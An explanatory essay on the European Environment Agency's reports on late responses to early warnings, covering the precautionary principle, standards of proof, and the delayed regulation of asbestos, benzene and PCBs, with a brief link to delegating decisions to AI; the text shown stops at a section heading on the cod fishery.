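# Late responses to early warnings of environmental and health hazards, and what they suggest about delegating to AI

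## The two European reports and the terms they use

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector in Britain, reported that asbestos dust injured the people who breathed it, and in 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) opens with those two dates. It was published by the European Environment Agency, which supplies the European Union's policy-makers with information on the environment. An early warning is the first credible evidence or reasoned argument that an activity may cause serious harm. The agency wanted to know how governments and others had dealt with such warnings, and why an effective response so often came years or decades late. It hoped the report's histories would help limit later harm without stifling innovation. A second, much longer volume followed in 2013.

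### Authors, cases and questions

The first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), contains fourteen case studies covering 1896 to 2000. It begins in 1896 because the first reports of injuries from radiation date from that year. Seven of the cases concern industrial substances: benzene; asbestos; PCBs, a family of chlorinated compounds; the halocarbons that damaged the ozone layer; sulphur dioxide; MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced lead; and tributyltin, a poison in ship paint. Five come from medicine and farming: radiation, the synthetic oestrogen DES, the antibiotics and the hormones that farmers gave livestock to speed growth, and BSE ("mad cow disease"). The other two are overfishing and the chemical pollution of the North American Great Lakes.

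Poul Harremoës, a Danish professor of environmental engineering, chaired the editorial team. The idea for the report came from David Gee, who had worked for trade unions and environmental groups for about twenty years before he joined the European Environment Agency in 1995. Most of the case authors took part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had carried out the first study to follow a group of exposed workers over time, and then worked for years in the US government to reduce such exposure. The agency disclosed all this and asked the authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight. Even so, their chapters are best read as informed testimony from people who had taken a side. The editors chose these hazards because the harm was by then well established.

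Each author answered four questions:

- When did the first credible scientific warning of harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when?
- What were the costs and benefits of that action or inaction, and who bore them?
- What can later decision-makers learn from it?

Most of them could not answer the third question. They were technical experts, not economists, and the editors saw no credible way to reduce the pros and cons of a decision to a single figure.

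The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has a wider scope than the first report, and its contributors worked from seven questions instead of four. It adds older hazards such as lead in petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, second-hand tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT. One group of chapters, on ecosystems, covers climate change, floods and the effect of insecticides on honeybees. Another covers nuclear accidents, genetically modified crops, invasive species, mobile phones and nanotechnology. Because there was often little science and almost no hindsight to draw on, the chapters in this second group are closer to forecasts than to histories. The volume also has chapters on costs, compensation for victims and why businesses ignore warnings. It tries to address false alarms too, which the agency admitted the first report had not studied.

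### Missed hazards, false alarms and the proof required

A false negative is a real hazard that people treated as safe or did not act on. Doctors prescribed DES, for example, to prevent miscarriage, although trial data from 1953 showed that it did not work in certain groups of mothers. Bans came twenty to thirty years later, after a rare vaginal cancer had appeared in the daughters of treated women. The 2001 report classed all fourteen of its cases as false negatives, which is a little too sweeping. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), Gee counted five precautionary actions among 34 case studies, and three of them (on cattle hormones, tributyltin and antibiotics in feed) concern subjects from the 2001 report.

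The opposite error is a false alarm, a warning of a harm that later evidence shows did not exist. The second volume's closing chapter, the European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* (2013), gives the American over-reaction to swine flu in the 1970s as an example. A regulatory false positive occurs when a regulator acts on a false alarm and later evidence shows with high confidence that the action was mistaken.

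Statisticians also use "false positive" and "false negative" for errors within a single study. By convention, researchers accept an effect as real only if chance alone would produce such a result less than, typically, once in 20 or once in 100 times, which keeps false positives rare. False negatives get much less attention, which the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) criticizes. A small study of something that varies a great deal can easily miss a real effect, so a study that finds no effect is weak evidence of safety unless it was large enough to detect one.

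Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm, makes such errors slower to correct. In London's 1854 cholera outbreak, people fell ill within hours of drinking bad water. The physician John Snow linked nearly all of 83 deaths to the Broad Street pump within days, and the authorities removed its handle the day after he recommended it. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear. By the time doctors see them, many more people have already breathed in the dust, and a ban can't undo their exposure.

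Snow acted without proof, after the Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory as untenable. Thirty years passed before Robert Koch announced the discovery of the cholera bacterium. The reports use "strength of evidence" to mean the level of proof that someone requires before acting, which can reasonably differ from case to case. In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill said he would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since no great harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. He would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel at home that they disliked.

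For the European Environment Agency, Gee arranged standards of proof on a scale. He put "beyond all reasonable doubt", the test in most criminal law, at 90 to 99 per cent, the "balance of probabilities" used in civil courts at 33 to 65 per cent, and a "scientific suspicion of risk" at 10 to 33 per cent. Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators could restrict a substance on suspicion, while a manufacturer had to show its safety beyond reasonable doubt. The percentages are illustrative rather than measured, but they show how widely two people who both say they follow the evidence can differ in how much proof they require. In the conclusions to the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the editors called the choice of level a political decision, because it determines who bears the consequences if the decision turns out wrong.

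### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* distinguishes three states of knowledge that everyday speech calls "uncertainty". Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Ignorance matters most to the reports' argument because the usual kind of risk assessment cannot deal with it, since an assessor cannot estimate the probability of an outcome that has not been identified.

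Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of halocarbons used in spray cans among other things, are the standard example. They were inert under ordinary conditions and less dangerous than the substances they replaced. Before 1974, when a hypothesis about their effect on the ozone layer appeared, regulators had not underestimated the chance of an ozone hole; the possibility had not occurred to them. An assessment of CFCs in 1960 could have been careful, honest and complete by the standards of its day and still have missed the one effect that mattered. (Some would say that scientists overlooked important clues before 1974, as Harremoës and colleagues acknowledged.)

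The editors proposed preparing for outcomes nobody has thought of by looking at properties that would make any surprise worse. CFCs, PCBs and MTBE were new to nature, and enough was known at the outset about how long they last and how far they spread to show that any problem would take many years to go away. Persistence isn't evidence of harm, but a regulator can use it to judge how long a mistake would last, and respond by limiting persistent substances, monitoring for the unexpected, and keeping several competing technologies in use so that no single failure is very large.

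The editors also distinguished ignorance across a whole society from ignorance among the people making a decision. CFCs before 1974 were an example of the first kind. MTBE was an example of the second, because information about its persistence and its taste and smell in water was available, but specialists in engines and air pollution had shaped the decision to use it. More research helps with the first kind of ignorance, and better communication helps with the second. The lines between these states of knowledge are also a matter of judgement. The European Environment Agency's 2001 table treats asbestos as a known risk from 1965, while Gee's 2013 table does so from 1930.

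### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, in its core form, is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious harm. The explicit idea dates from 1970s West Germany, where scientists and policy-makers could not establish why forests were dying. The German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, covered research, monitoring and cleaner production as well as early action, and it required the costs of prevention to be proportionate to the likely benefits.

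Later versions differ a good deal. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a count of nineteen and compares three that matter most in the debate. The first is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. The second is a 2000 communication in which the European Commission set out its policy. The third is the Wingspread Statement, which a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists drew up.

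| Version | How severe the harm must be | What evidence it takes | Who must supply the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A real threat, short of full scientific certainty | Not specified |
| European Commission (2000) | Potentially dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health that may be inconsistent with the EU's chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern, after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Decided case by case; the task may fall to any party, including the regulator |
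| Wingspread | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Cause and effect may remain unproven | Whoever proposes the activity |

Suppose that one study links a new pesticide to bee deaths. Under the Rio wording, a government that judged the threat serious could not use a lack of proof as a reason to delay, but it would only have to take "cost-effective measures". Under the Commission's wording, officials would first evaluate the study, then weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of waiting, and review any restriction as new data came in. Under the Wingspread wording, the manufacturer would have to show that the pesticide was safe, even if the suspected harm was small.

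Critics say the precautionary principle is vague, focuses on the worst case, and neglects the benefits lost through restriction. Garnett and Parsons found some support for the charge of vagueness when they examined fifteen EU laws and judicial decisions. Legislators had not followed the Commission's guidance consistently, though judges came closer. The European Environment Agency later wrote its own working definition, without the string of negatives in the Rio text. It calls for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence" and for considering the pros and cons of both action and inaction, and who receives them. This definition is clearer about what to weigh but does not specify how much evidence is appropriate in a given case.

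### The twelve lessons of 2001

The editors condensed the fourteen case studies into twelve lessons. The European Environment Agency's starting framework came from an earlier European project on technological risk, so the editors used the cases partly to test and fill out ideas that some of them already held.

Lessons 1 to 4 are about the limits of knowledge. Regulators should allow for ignorance as well as risk and uncertainty, pay for long-term monitoring and research into early warnings, search for blind spots in the science they rely on, and break down barriers between disciplines. A British expert committee under Michael Swann foresaw in the late 1960s that antibiotics in animal feed could produce resistant bacteria, yet researchers did not follow up on its concerns until the 1990s.

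The next three lessons widen what regulators appraise. Lesson 5 is to consider how people will use a product in practice. Officials assumed that PCBs would stay inside closed equipment, but some leaked out, and some users dumped them illegally. Lesson 6 is to scrutinise claimed benefits as closely as risks. Experts have rarely adopted such a rule, but they did for radiation in the 1950s, after dubious uses such as X-raying children's feet to fit shoes had become fashionable. Lesson 7 is to compare a product with other ways of meeting the same need, and to favour diverse and adaptable technologies.

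Lessons 8 to 10, on who takes part, are to draw on the knowledge of lay people as well as specialists, to take account of the values of different groups, and to keep regulators independent of the interests they regulate. During the BSE crisis, British slaughterhouse workers knew that their industry was widely ignoring the rules for separating risky offal from meat, but senior officials did not know this. In California in the 1930s, scientists at a state agency who criticised the management of the sardine fishery lost their jobs.

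Lesson 11 is to reduce institutional obstacles, such as the national interests that may help to explain why Norway accepted the evidence on acid rain in 1976 and Britain only in 1985. Lesson 12 is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting on reasonable grounds for concern. This is hard to reconcile with much of the rest of the list, which is mostly advice to regulators to find out more. In the Great Lakes case, researchers began with dying birds and looked for the cause. As researchers from other disciplines joined in, they suggested further causes, which weakened the case for controlling any one chemical. A wider inquiry tends to favour caution when it starts from a substance and looks for possible harms, but it can have the reverse effect when it starts from a harm and looks for the substance. The editors thought that regulators could properly keep a restriction in place while such doubts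 remained, but that keeping it after research had cleared the substance would not be precaution.

### What the 2013 conclusion added

The second volume reprinted the twelve lessons unchanged, but its conclusion put more weight on acting quickly. The European Environment Agency gave two reasons. The first was "harm expansion", meaning that hazards tend to prove wider than the first warning suggested and to do damage at lower doses. In 1951 researchers identified lung cancer as an effect of smoking, and they later added other cancers, heart disease and damage to the foetus. The second reason was lock-in, where investment, habit and lost alternatives make a technology hard to abandon. Lead in petrol, asbestos, CFCs and PCBs were all near-monopolies, sold at prices that left out the harm they did, and cheaper or safer substitutes had little chance to develop.

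The conclusion also argues explicitly for tolerating more false alarms. If a warning leads to both a restriction and more research, and the research shows the warning to be false, the regulator can lift the restriction, and society has lost some years of benefit. If nobody acts and the research confirms the danger much later, the damage may be permanent. The conclusion also cites a review of 88 alleged false positives that confirmed only four as false. The reasoning is sound where the harm is irreversible and the lost benefit is modest or recoverable. It is weaker where delay can kill people, as it can with a medicine, and the European Environment Agency had granted in 2001 that too much precaution can also be expensive.

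Several proposals were more practical. The editors wanted legal protection for scientists and others who give early warnings, taxes that make polluters pay as evidence of harm grows, compensation funds that industries finance before any harm occurs, and more public money for research into hazards. By their figures, such research received about 1 per cent of what EU programmes spent between 2002 and 2013 on developing products from nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. Gee's chapter in the same volume gives about 3 per cent over two decades.

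The editors wrote that industries were racing to introduce new technologies with limited understanding of their possible effects. The same questions now arise about AI delegation, which means handing over to AI systems tasks, judgments or decisions that people used to handle. Organisations are adopting it while researchers still disagree about which harms are possible, let alone how likely they are. Some of the warnings about it may be early warnings and others false alarms. People who have to decide before anyone can tell which are which have reason to ask how such decisions turned out in the past.

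## How long the delays lasted for asbestos, benzene and PCBs

Between 1897 and 1899, doctors and inspectors published warnings about asbestos, benzene and the chemical family that PCBs belong to. People still breathe or swallow all three. The delay of roughly a hundred years combines several shorter ones. First someone has to detect the harm, then scientists and officials have to accept the evidence, and governments have to act on it. Exposure can then continue for decades because the material is already in buildings, fuel or the food chain.

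The dates below follow Britain for asbestos and the United States for benzene. Those for PCBs come from several countries.

| | Asbestos | Benzene | PCBs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale use begins | 1879 | 1910–1914 | 1929 |
| First warning | 1898, lung injury | 1897, bone marrow failure | 1899, skin disease from related chemicals |
| Evidence accepted | 1930, asbestosis; 1964, mesothelioma | 1948, blood disorders; 1976, leukaemia | Late 1960s, poisoning and pollution |
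| First binding limits | 1931 | 1948 in Massachusetts; 1971 nationwide | 1972 in Sweden |
| Ban or strict limit | 1999 | 1987 | 1979, end of US production |
| Exposure ends | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

### Asbestos

Commercial mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. Lucy Deane gave her warning nineteen years after the mine opened, describing sharp, glass-like particles under the microscope and citing lung injuries that doctors had attributed to the work. According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the 2001 report, nobody refuted her. Officials ignored her, as they ignored two other women inspectors who made similar observations in 1909 and 1910.

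In 1906 Montague Murray, a London physician, told a government committee about a patient he had seen in 1899, a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray added that employers were now taking more care over dust. The committee did not check the man's story, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In France that year, the factory inspector Denis Auribault reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work. Greenberg (2008) notes that their factory had converted from cotton only five years earlier, and that Auribault recommended ventilation and respirators. The French authorities did little with his report.

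Experiments on rats in 1911 gave what a later inspector called reasonable grounds for suspecting that asbestos dust was harmful. The British Factory Department pressed for exhaust fans in the dustiest processes, but inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to go further. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They had no better science than the British inspectors, but they could act on weaker evidence because wrongly turning away a customer lost them only a premium.

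Two British inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, published a proper survey in 1930. They examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. The rate was 66 per cent among people with twenty years or more in the job and zero among those with less than four. The survey probably underestimated the disease, because it covered only people still well enough to work. The world's first dust regulations followed in 1931. Acceptance of asbestosis thus came 32 years after Deane's report, and legislation came a year later. Inspectors could have done much the same survey soon after that report, with the methods of the time.

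The new rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out insulation workers and others who used the products, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions before 1969. Meanwhile, evidence was growing that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1932 Reginald Tage, a freelance investigator, told the Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients who also had cancer, and doctors in several countries soon described lung cancer in asbestos workers. German officials accepted the link as causal in 1938 and made the disease eligible for compensation in 1943. In Britain the epidemiologist Richard Doll studied workers with at least twenty years' exposure at a Rochdale factory and in 1955 reported ten times the expected rate of lung cancer, although the company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. The British government took about thirty more years to compensate lung cancer,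 and then only in people who also had asbestosis.

The rise of smoking is an innocent explanation for part of the gap between the two countries. Lung cancer was still uncommon in 1938, so a cluster among asbestos workers stood out. Once smoking had made the disease common, the effect of asbestos was harder to separate from that of smoking. Later research found that asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold.

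The third disease was mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. In 1955 a South African doctor, Sleggs, noticed an unusual number of cases near the asbestos mines and sent some to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. They talked to the families and colleagues of 47 patients and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Many had never worked with it, and some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and most lung cancers had needed ten years or more. In London, Newhouse and Thompson found a similar pattern among 76 patients. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of one factory.

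Wagner and his colleagues linked asbestos to mesothelioma in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease. British regulations of 1969 allowed 2 million fibres per cubic metre of factory air, a limit that took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. In 1984 the government lowered the limit to 500,000 fibres for white asbestos and 200,000 for brown. Two years later the World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that white, brown and blue asbestos all cause cancer and that there was no known safe level for any of them. Britain's ban took effect in 1999, 35 years after most experts had accepted the link.

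Gee and Greenberg do not think the later discovery of cancers excuses the earlier inaction. Strict dust control aimed only at preventing asbestosis would also have reduced the number of cancers, including those nobody yet knew to look for.

### Benzene

Benzene evaporates easily and dissolves rubber and glue well. In Sweden in 1897, Santessen reported aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, among young women in a factory. The same year, LeNoir and Claude described haemorrhages in a French dry-cleaning worker. In *Benzene*, a chapter of the 2001 report, Infante dates the knowledge that benzene poisons bone marrow to these two publications. Most industrial use came later. Rubber manufacturers adopted benzene as a solvent between 1910 and 1914, and after the First World War its use spread to paint, hats, artificial leather and motor fuel.

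At high concentrations, the harm from benzene was obvious, and some workers died within months of starting the job. In 1926 Greenburg and colleagues surveyed twelve American plants and found abnormally low white-cell counts in 32 per cent of the workers, who were breathing air with 90 parts per million (ppm) of benzene or more. Greenburg recommended using other solvents instead. Two years later French doctors published the first case of leukaemia in a benzene worker.

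By 1939 researchers had also reported benzene poisoning at less than 25 ppm and, in one case, less than 10. Yet in 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, recommended a limit of 100 ppm. It lowered the limit to 50 in 1947, 35 in 1948 and 25 in 1957. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, concluded in 1948 that the only absolutely safe level was zero, but recommended 50 ppm or less. According to Infante, the experts who set such limits based them on what factories could easily achieve, and many factories still exceeded them. Hospitals in Milan and Pavia treated more than 200 benzene workers for blood disease between 1942 and 1965, 34 of them for acute leukaemia, after exposures mostly of 200 to 500 ppm. Turkish shoemakers switched to benzene-based glue in 1961 because it was cheaper, and an epidemic of leukaemia and anaemia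 followed in the 1970s.

Infante is less convincing on what people at particular factories knew. Sixty workers at a Swedish raincoat factory fell ill in 1940 and 1941, and he finds it incomprehensible that the managers had not heard of the 1897 cases in the same industry. But elsewhere in the chapter he says the 1897 cases occurred in bicycle tyre manufacturing. If that is right, the managers' ignorance is easier to believe.

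It took longer to establish that benzene causes leukaemia than that it causes anaemia. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research agency, thought in 1974 that benzene might cause leukaemia, and in August 1976 it called the proof conclusive, but nobody had good evidence about dose. In *Leukaemia in Benzene Workers*, Infante, Wagoner and colleagues then traced people who had worked with benzene in the 1940s and checked who had died by 1975. They found a fivefold risk of leukaemia overall and a tenfold excess of deaths from two types, myeloid and monocytic.

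### What the Supreme Court required in 1980

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace exposure limits, responded in 1977 with an emergency order to cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. An appeals court blocked the order two days before it was due to take effect. OSHA held hearings and issued a permanent standard with the same 1 ppm limit in 1978. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the standard, and the appeals court struck it down. The Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four in July 1980.

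Both sides accepted that benzene was dangerous at high doses, but they disagreed about exposures of 10 ppm and below. OSHA's policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly reach. It therefore never tried to show that workers exposed to 10 ppm were in danger, and asked the public only whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level.

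Justice Stevens rejected that policy in the lead opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). He wrote that Congress had wanted safe workplaces, but that "safe" did not mean free of all risk. Before setting a standard, OSHA had to find that existing conditions posed a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it. It also had to produce substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present such a risk. On Gee's later scale of proof, this is the balance of probabilities, a much higher standard than scientific suspicion.

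Stevens left it mostly to OSHA to decide what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might be. (Infante's chapter misquotes the one-in-a-billion figure as one in a million.) OSHA could set its threshold anywhere in the millionfold range between the two. It did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, although a fourth, Powell, agreed that OSHA had failed to prove its case.

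Cost was a major factor in the reasoning. By OSHA's figures, the standard required about $266 million in investment and would reduce exposure for only 35,000 employees. Powell wanted to go further than Stevens and make the agency show that costs were reasonable in relation to benefits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The court left that question open until the following year, when it upheld a cotton dust standard although OSHA had not compared costs with benefits, as the US Supreme Court's *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards* reports.

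OSHA later treated one extra death per 1,000 workers, over a working life of 45 years, as significant. This made estimates of risk at low doses decisive, but they differed widely. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one for every 2,000 workers, which is below OSHA's threshold. OSHA's own later estimate was ten extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at only 1 ppm. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the witness was describing the doses workers actually received. But the gap shows how much depended on reconstructing past exposures that nobody had measured, and experts argued over those reconstructions for years.

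In 1987 OSHA issued a new standard of 1 ppm, which it had first proposed ten years earlier. Infante and a colleague used OSHA's estimate of risk to calculate that the extra exposure in that decade would eventually cause 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, a related cancer. Another analyst, counting only certain leukaemias, estimated the risk at 1 ppm to be between 0.02 and 5.1 deaths per 1,000, so the delay could have caused far fewer deaths. Infante thinks this analysis rests on biased data, but he is not a neutral judge because he conducted the original study.

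Later evidence supported caution. In a large study of Chinese workers in the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers found raised rates of blood cancers in a group exposed to an average of only 1.2 ppm of benzene for five and a half years. The 1987 standard allowed an American worker to accumulate nearly seven times that total dose over a career. Most American workplaces were by then well below the limit, at 0.2 to 0.3 ppm or less.

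### PCBs

Chemists first made PCBs in 1881, but mass production began only in 1929, when manufacturers of electrical equipment wanted an insulating fluid that would not burn easily. The European Environment Agency's chapter on PCBs, by Janna Koppe and Jane Keys, begins its chronology in 1899. By that year doctors had identified chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease, in workers who handled chlorinated organic chemicals.

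In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York, who handled PCBs and related compounds, developed chloracne. Three died, and autopsies on two of them showed severe liver damage. The company asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate, and he found the same damage in rats. He published his results and presented them in 1937 at a meeting that included the US Public Health Service, health officials from two states, and Monsanto, which made PCBs in the United States. Detecting the harm had taken about eight years from the start of mass production, but the warning had almost no effect for the next thirty.

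A chance discovery revived the question in 1966, when the Swedish chemist Søren Jensen was looking for DDT in sea eagles and found molecules he could not identify. They survived boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid, and he needed two more years to show that they were PCBs. In 1968 about 1,800 people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil into which PCBs had apparently leaked from a heating pipe. Jensen published his full results on Baltic wildlife in 1969.

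Governments then acted fairly quickly. Sweden banned PCBs in 1972 for open uses such as paint and sealants, and the industrialised countries of the OECD agreed on a similar ban the next year. The US Congress restricted PCBs in 1976, and American production ended in 1979. But most of these measures did not apply to equipment already in use, and factories in parts of eastern Europe kept producing PCBs until the mid-1980s. Total output from 1929 to 1988, excluding the Soviet Union and China, was about 1.5 million tonnes.

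The evidence also became more complicated. In 1971 Monsanto withdrew its most heavily chlorinated mixtures because scientists then believed that molecules with fewer chlorine atoms were less toxic. Scientists later found that the position of the atoms mattered as well as their number. Animals also retain some of the more toxic forms, so PCBs in food can be more harmful than the mixtures originally sold. Mink that ate contaminated fish from the Great Lakes suffered about as much harm as mink given three times the quantity of a commercial mixture.

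As with asbestos, researchers found new kinds of harm from PCBs at lower doses. By the 1970s nearly 80 per cent of female seals in the Baltic were infertile, and those with higher levels of PCBs had more damage to the uterus. In the 1990s researchers followed children whose mothers had eaten a lot of fish from Lake Michigan. At 11, those with the highest exposure before birth had lower IQ scores and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. A Dutch study of 400 healthy mothers and babies with only ordinary background exposure had more mixed results. The children with more prenatal exposure paid less attention during play at three and a half, but a neurological effect seen at 18 months had disappeared.

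### Which warning counts as the first

All these delays depend on a choice of starting date, and for each substance there are at least three reasonable candidates.

| End point | Possible first warning | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| British asbestos ban in force, 1999 | 1898, Deane's report | 101 years |
| | 1930, survey of asbestosis | 69 years |
| | 1960, mesothelioma paper | 39 years |
| US benzene limit of 1 ppm, 1987 | 1897, aplastic anaemia | 90 years |
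| | 1928, first leukaemia case | 59 years |
| | 1977, fivefold risk of leukaemia | 10 years |
| End of US PCB production, 1979 | 1899, chloracne | 80 years |
| | 1937, liver damage in rats | 42 years |
| | 1966, sea eagles | 13 years |

The 1898 date for asbestos is well supported. Deane was not a doctor, but she correctly identified the material and how it entered the body, and she described cases with a medical diagnosis. Her evidence justified dust control and a survey of workers, but few governments would have banned a useful mineral because of it. It is therefore fairer to measure from 1898 to the 1931 regulations, a delay of 33 years, and to measure the delay in banning asbestos from the 1960s.

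The 1897 date for benzene is sound as an early warning of bone marrow damage, but it is less useful for judging how late the 1 ppm limit came, because that limit was a response to cancer.

The weakest of the three starting dates is 1899, for PCBs. Doctors described chloracne thirty years before anyone mass-produced PCBs, in workers who handled other compounds. That was a reason to test any new chlorinated chemical before selling it, which nobody did, but it wasn't evidence about PCBs. The late 1930s are a better starting point, even though the Halowax workers had handled a mixture. Counting only from Jensen's first finding makes Sweden's response look quick, at six years.

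Hindsight tends to lengthen all these figures, because a historian who knows which hazards proved real can search the archives for the earliest correct report, while an official in 1898 had to pick it out from all the others. Measured from the later dates, the delays still range from one to four decades.

### The cases that a delay hides

Latency makes the harm from such delays hard to see while they last. Suppose each year of exposure to a material causes 100 cases of disease, each appearing 30 years later, and a government bans the material after 40 years. By then exposure has caused 4,000 cases, but only the 1,000 from the first ten years have appeared. The other 3,000 people will fall ill over the next 30 years whatever the government does.

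More generally, let *r* be the number of cases that a year of exposure causes, *L* the latency and *D* the time before action, with *D* longer than *L*. By the time of action, exposure has caused *rD* cases, of which *r*(*D* − *L*) are visible and *rL* are still hidden. The hidden number doesn't depend on *D*. A government that acted as soon as the first patients appeared, in year 30, would still face about 3,000 future cases. Each further year of waiting adds 100 cases to the total, which won't appear for another 30 years. After a ban, new cases continue at the old rate for three decades, so during that time the ban appears to have no effect.

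Asbestos causes lung cancer after an average of 20 to 25 years, and mesothelioma after about 40. Use of a hazardous substance tends to grow over time, which hides more of the harm. If the number of cases caused each year rises steadily from zero, fewer than 7 per cent of the cases caused by year 40 have appeared by then, compared with 25 per cent in the simpler case where the number stays constant.

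The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a study done for Greenpeace, the country could expect 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, and a ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of them. Greenpeace had an interest in a high number, but the proportion is plausible for a delay of 28 years.

Latency also gives defenders of a material an argument that nobody can refute at the time. Factories usually become cleaner over the years, and the people now falling ill breathed the dust of decades ago, so defenders can always reply that today's levels are much lower and probably safe. Murray made this argument in 1906. At a New York conference in 1964, researchers suggested that the specific hazards to life in the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory might have been "completely eliminated", although few people had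 worked in the new conditions long enough to develop cancer. This problem, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna", affects honest scientists as much as company spokesmen.

Regulators can partly overcome the long wait for disease to appear by watching for damage that shows up sooner. Greenburg's blood counts showed that benzene was harming workers long before anyone could have counted the leukaemia deaths. The European Environment Agency noted that asbestos and PCBs also had obvious short-term effects decades before the slower diseases appeared, yet no one monitored workers systematically. This method would not have worked for CFCs and BSE, which gave no such early signs.

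### Deaths and rules in 2025 and 2026

Asbestos deaths today mostly result from exposure decades ago. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) puts deaths from exposure at work at more than 200,000 a year, over 70 per cent of all deaths from work-related cancer. The organisation's figure for 2004 was 107,000, according to *Global Asbestos Mortality* (2025) by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group. The group also cites a 2017 paper which suggests that the number could exceed 300,000. The rise partly reflects revised estimates, so it does not show that deaths have doubled. Britain has firmer numbers for mesothelioma, because the disease has one main cause and doctors record it on death certificates. Takala (2025), a former president of the International Commission on Occupational Health, gives 2,257 British deaths from it in 2024, a quarter of a century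 after the ban. Leukaemia has many causes, so any comparable figure for benzene is much less reliable.

More than 50 countries prohibit the use of asbestos, but well over a hundred do not. Even where installing it is illegal, builders still encounter it when they renovate or demolish buildings. A 2023 EU directive lowered the limits on workers' exposure, and member states had until 21 December 2025 to write it into national law. The European Commission has since added practical guidelines on training and dust control, as reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Stronger protection for workers with new asbestos guidelines*.

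Nobody has banned benzene outright, and industry makes about 40 million tonnes of it a year. Around 90 per cent is used to make other chemicals, including ingredients of plastics and nylon (INSST, *Benzene*, 2023). The EU allows no more than 1 per cent in petrol. The EU's workplace limit for benzene fell to 0.2 ppm in April 2026, a fifth of the limit OSHA set in 1987.

PCBs are no longer made for sale, but old transformers and building sealants still contain them. A 1996 EU directive set a 2010 deadline for phasing them out. The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent pollutants, gave its members until 2025 to stop using PCBs in equipment and until 2028 to deal safely with the waste. None of these deadlines covers the PCBs that have already escaped into rivers, seabeds and animals, most of which nobody can recover.

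## Why action stalls after a hazard is known

Even counting from the later dates, governments took one to four decades to ban or strictly limit asbestos, benzene and PCBs. The European Environment Agency suggested in the preface to its 2001 report that a lack of "political will" mattered more than a lack of information, a point Philippe Grandjean quotes in the agency's *Implications for science and governance* (2013). That may be true, but anyone who knows of a hazard and does nothing could be said to lack will, so it explains little. The case histories explain more where they show why waiting appealed to the people who had to decide.

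### Present costs and later benefits in the cod fishery

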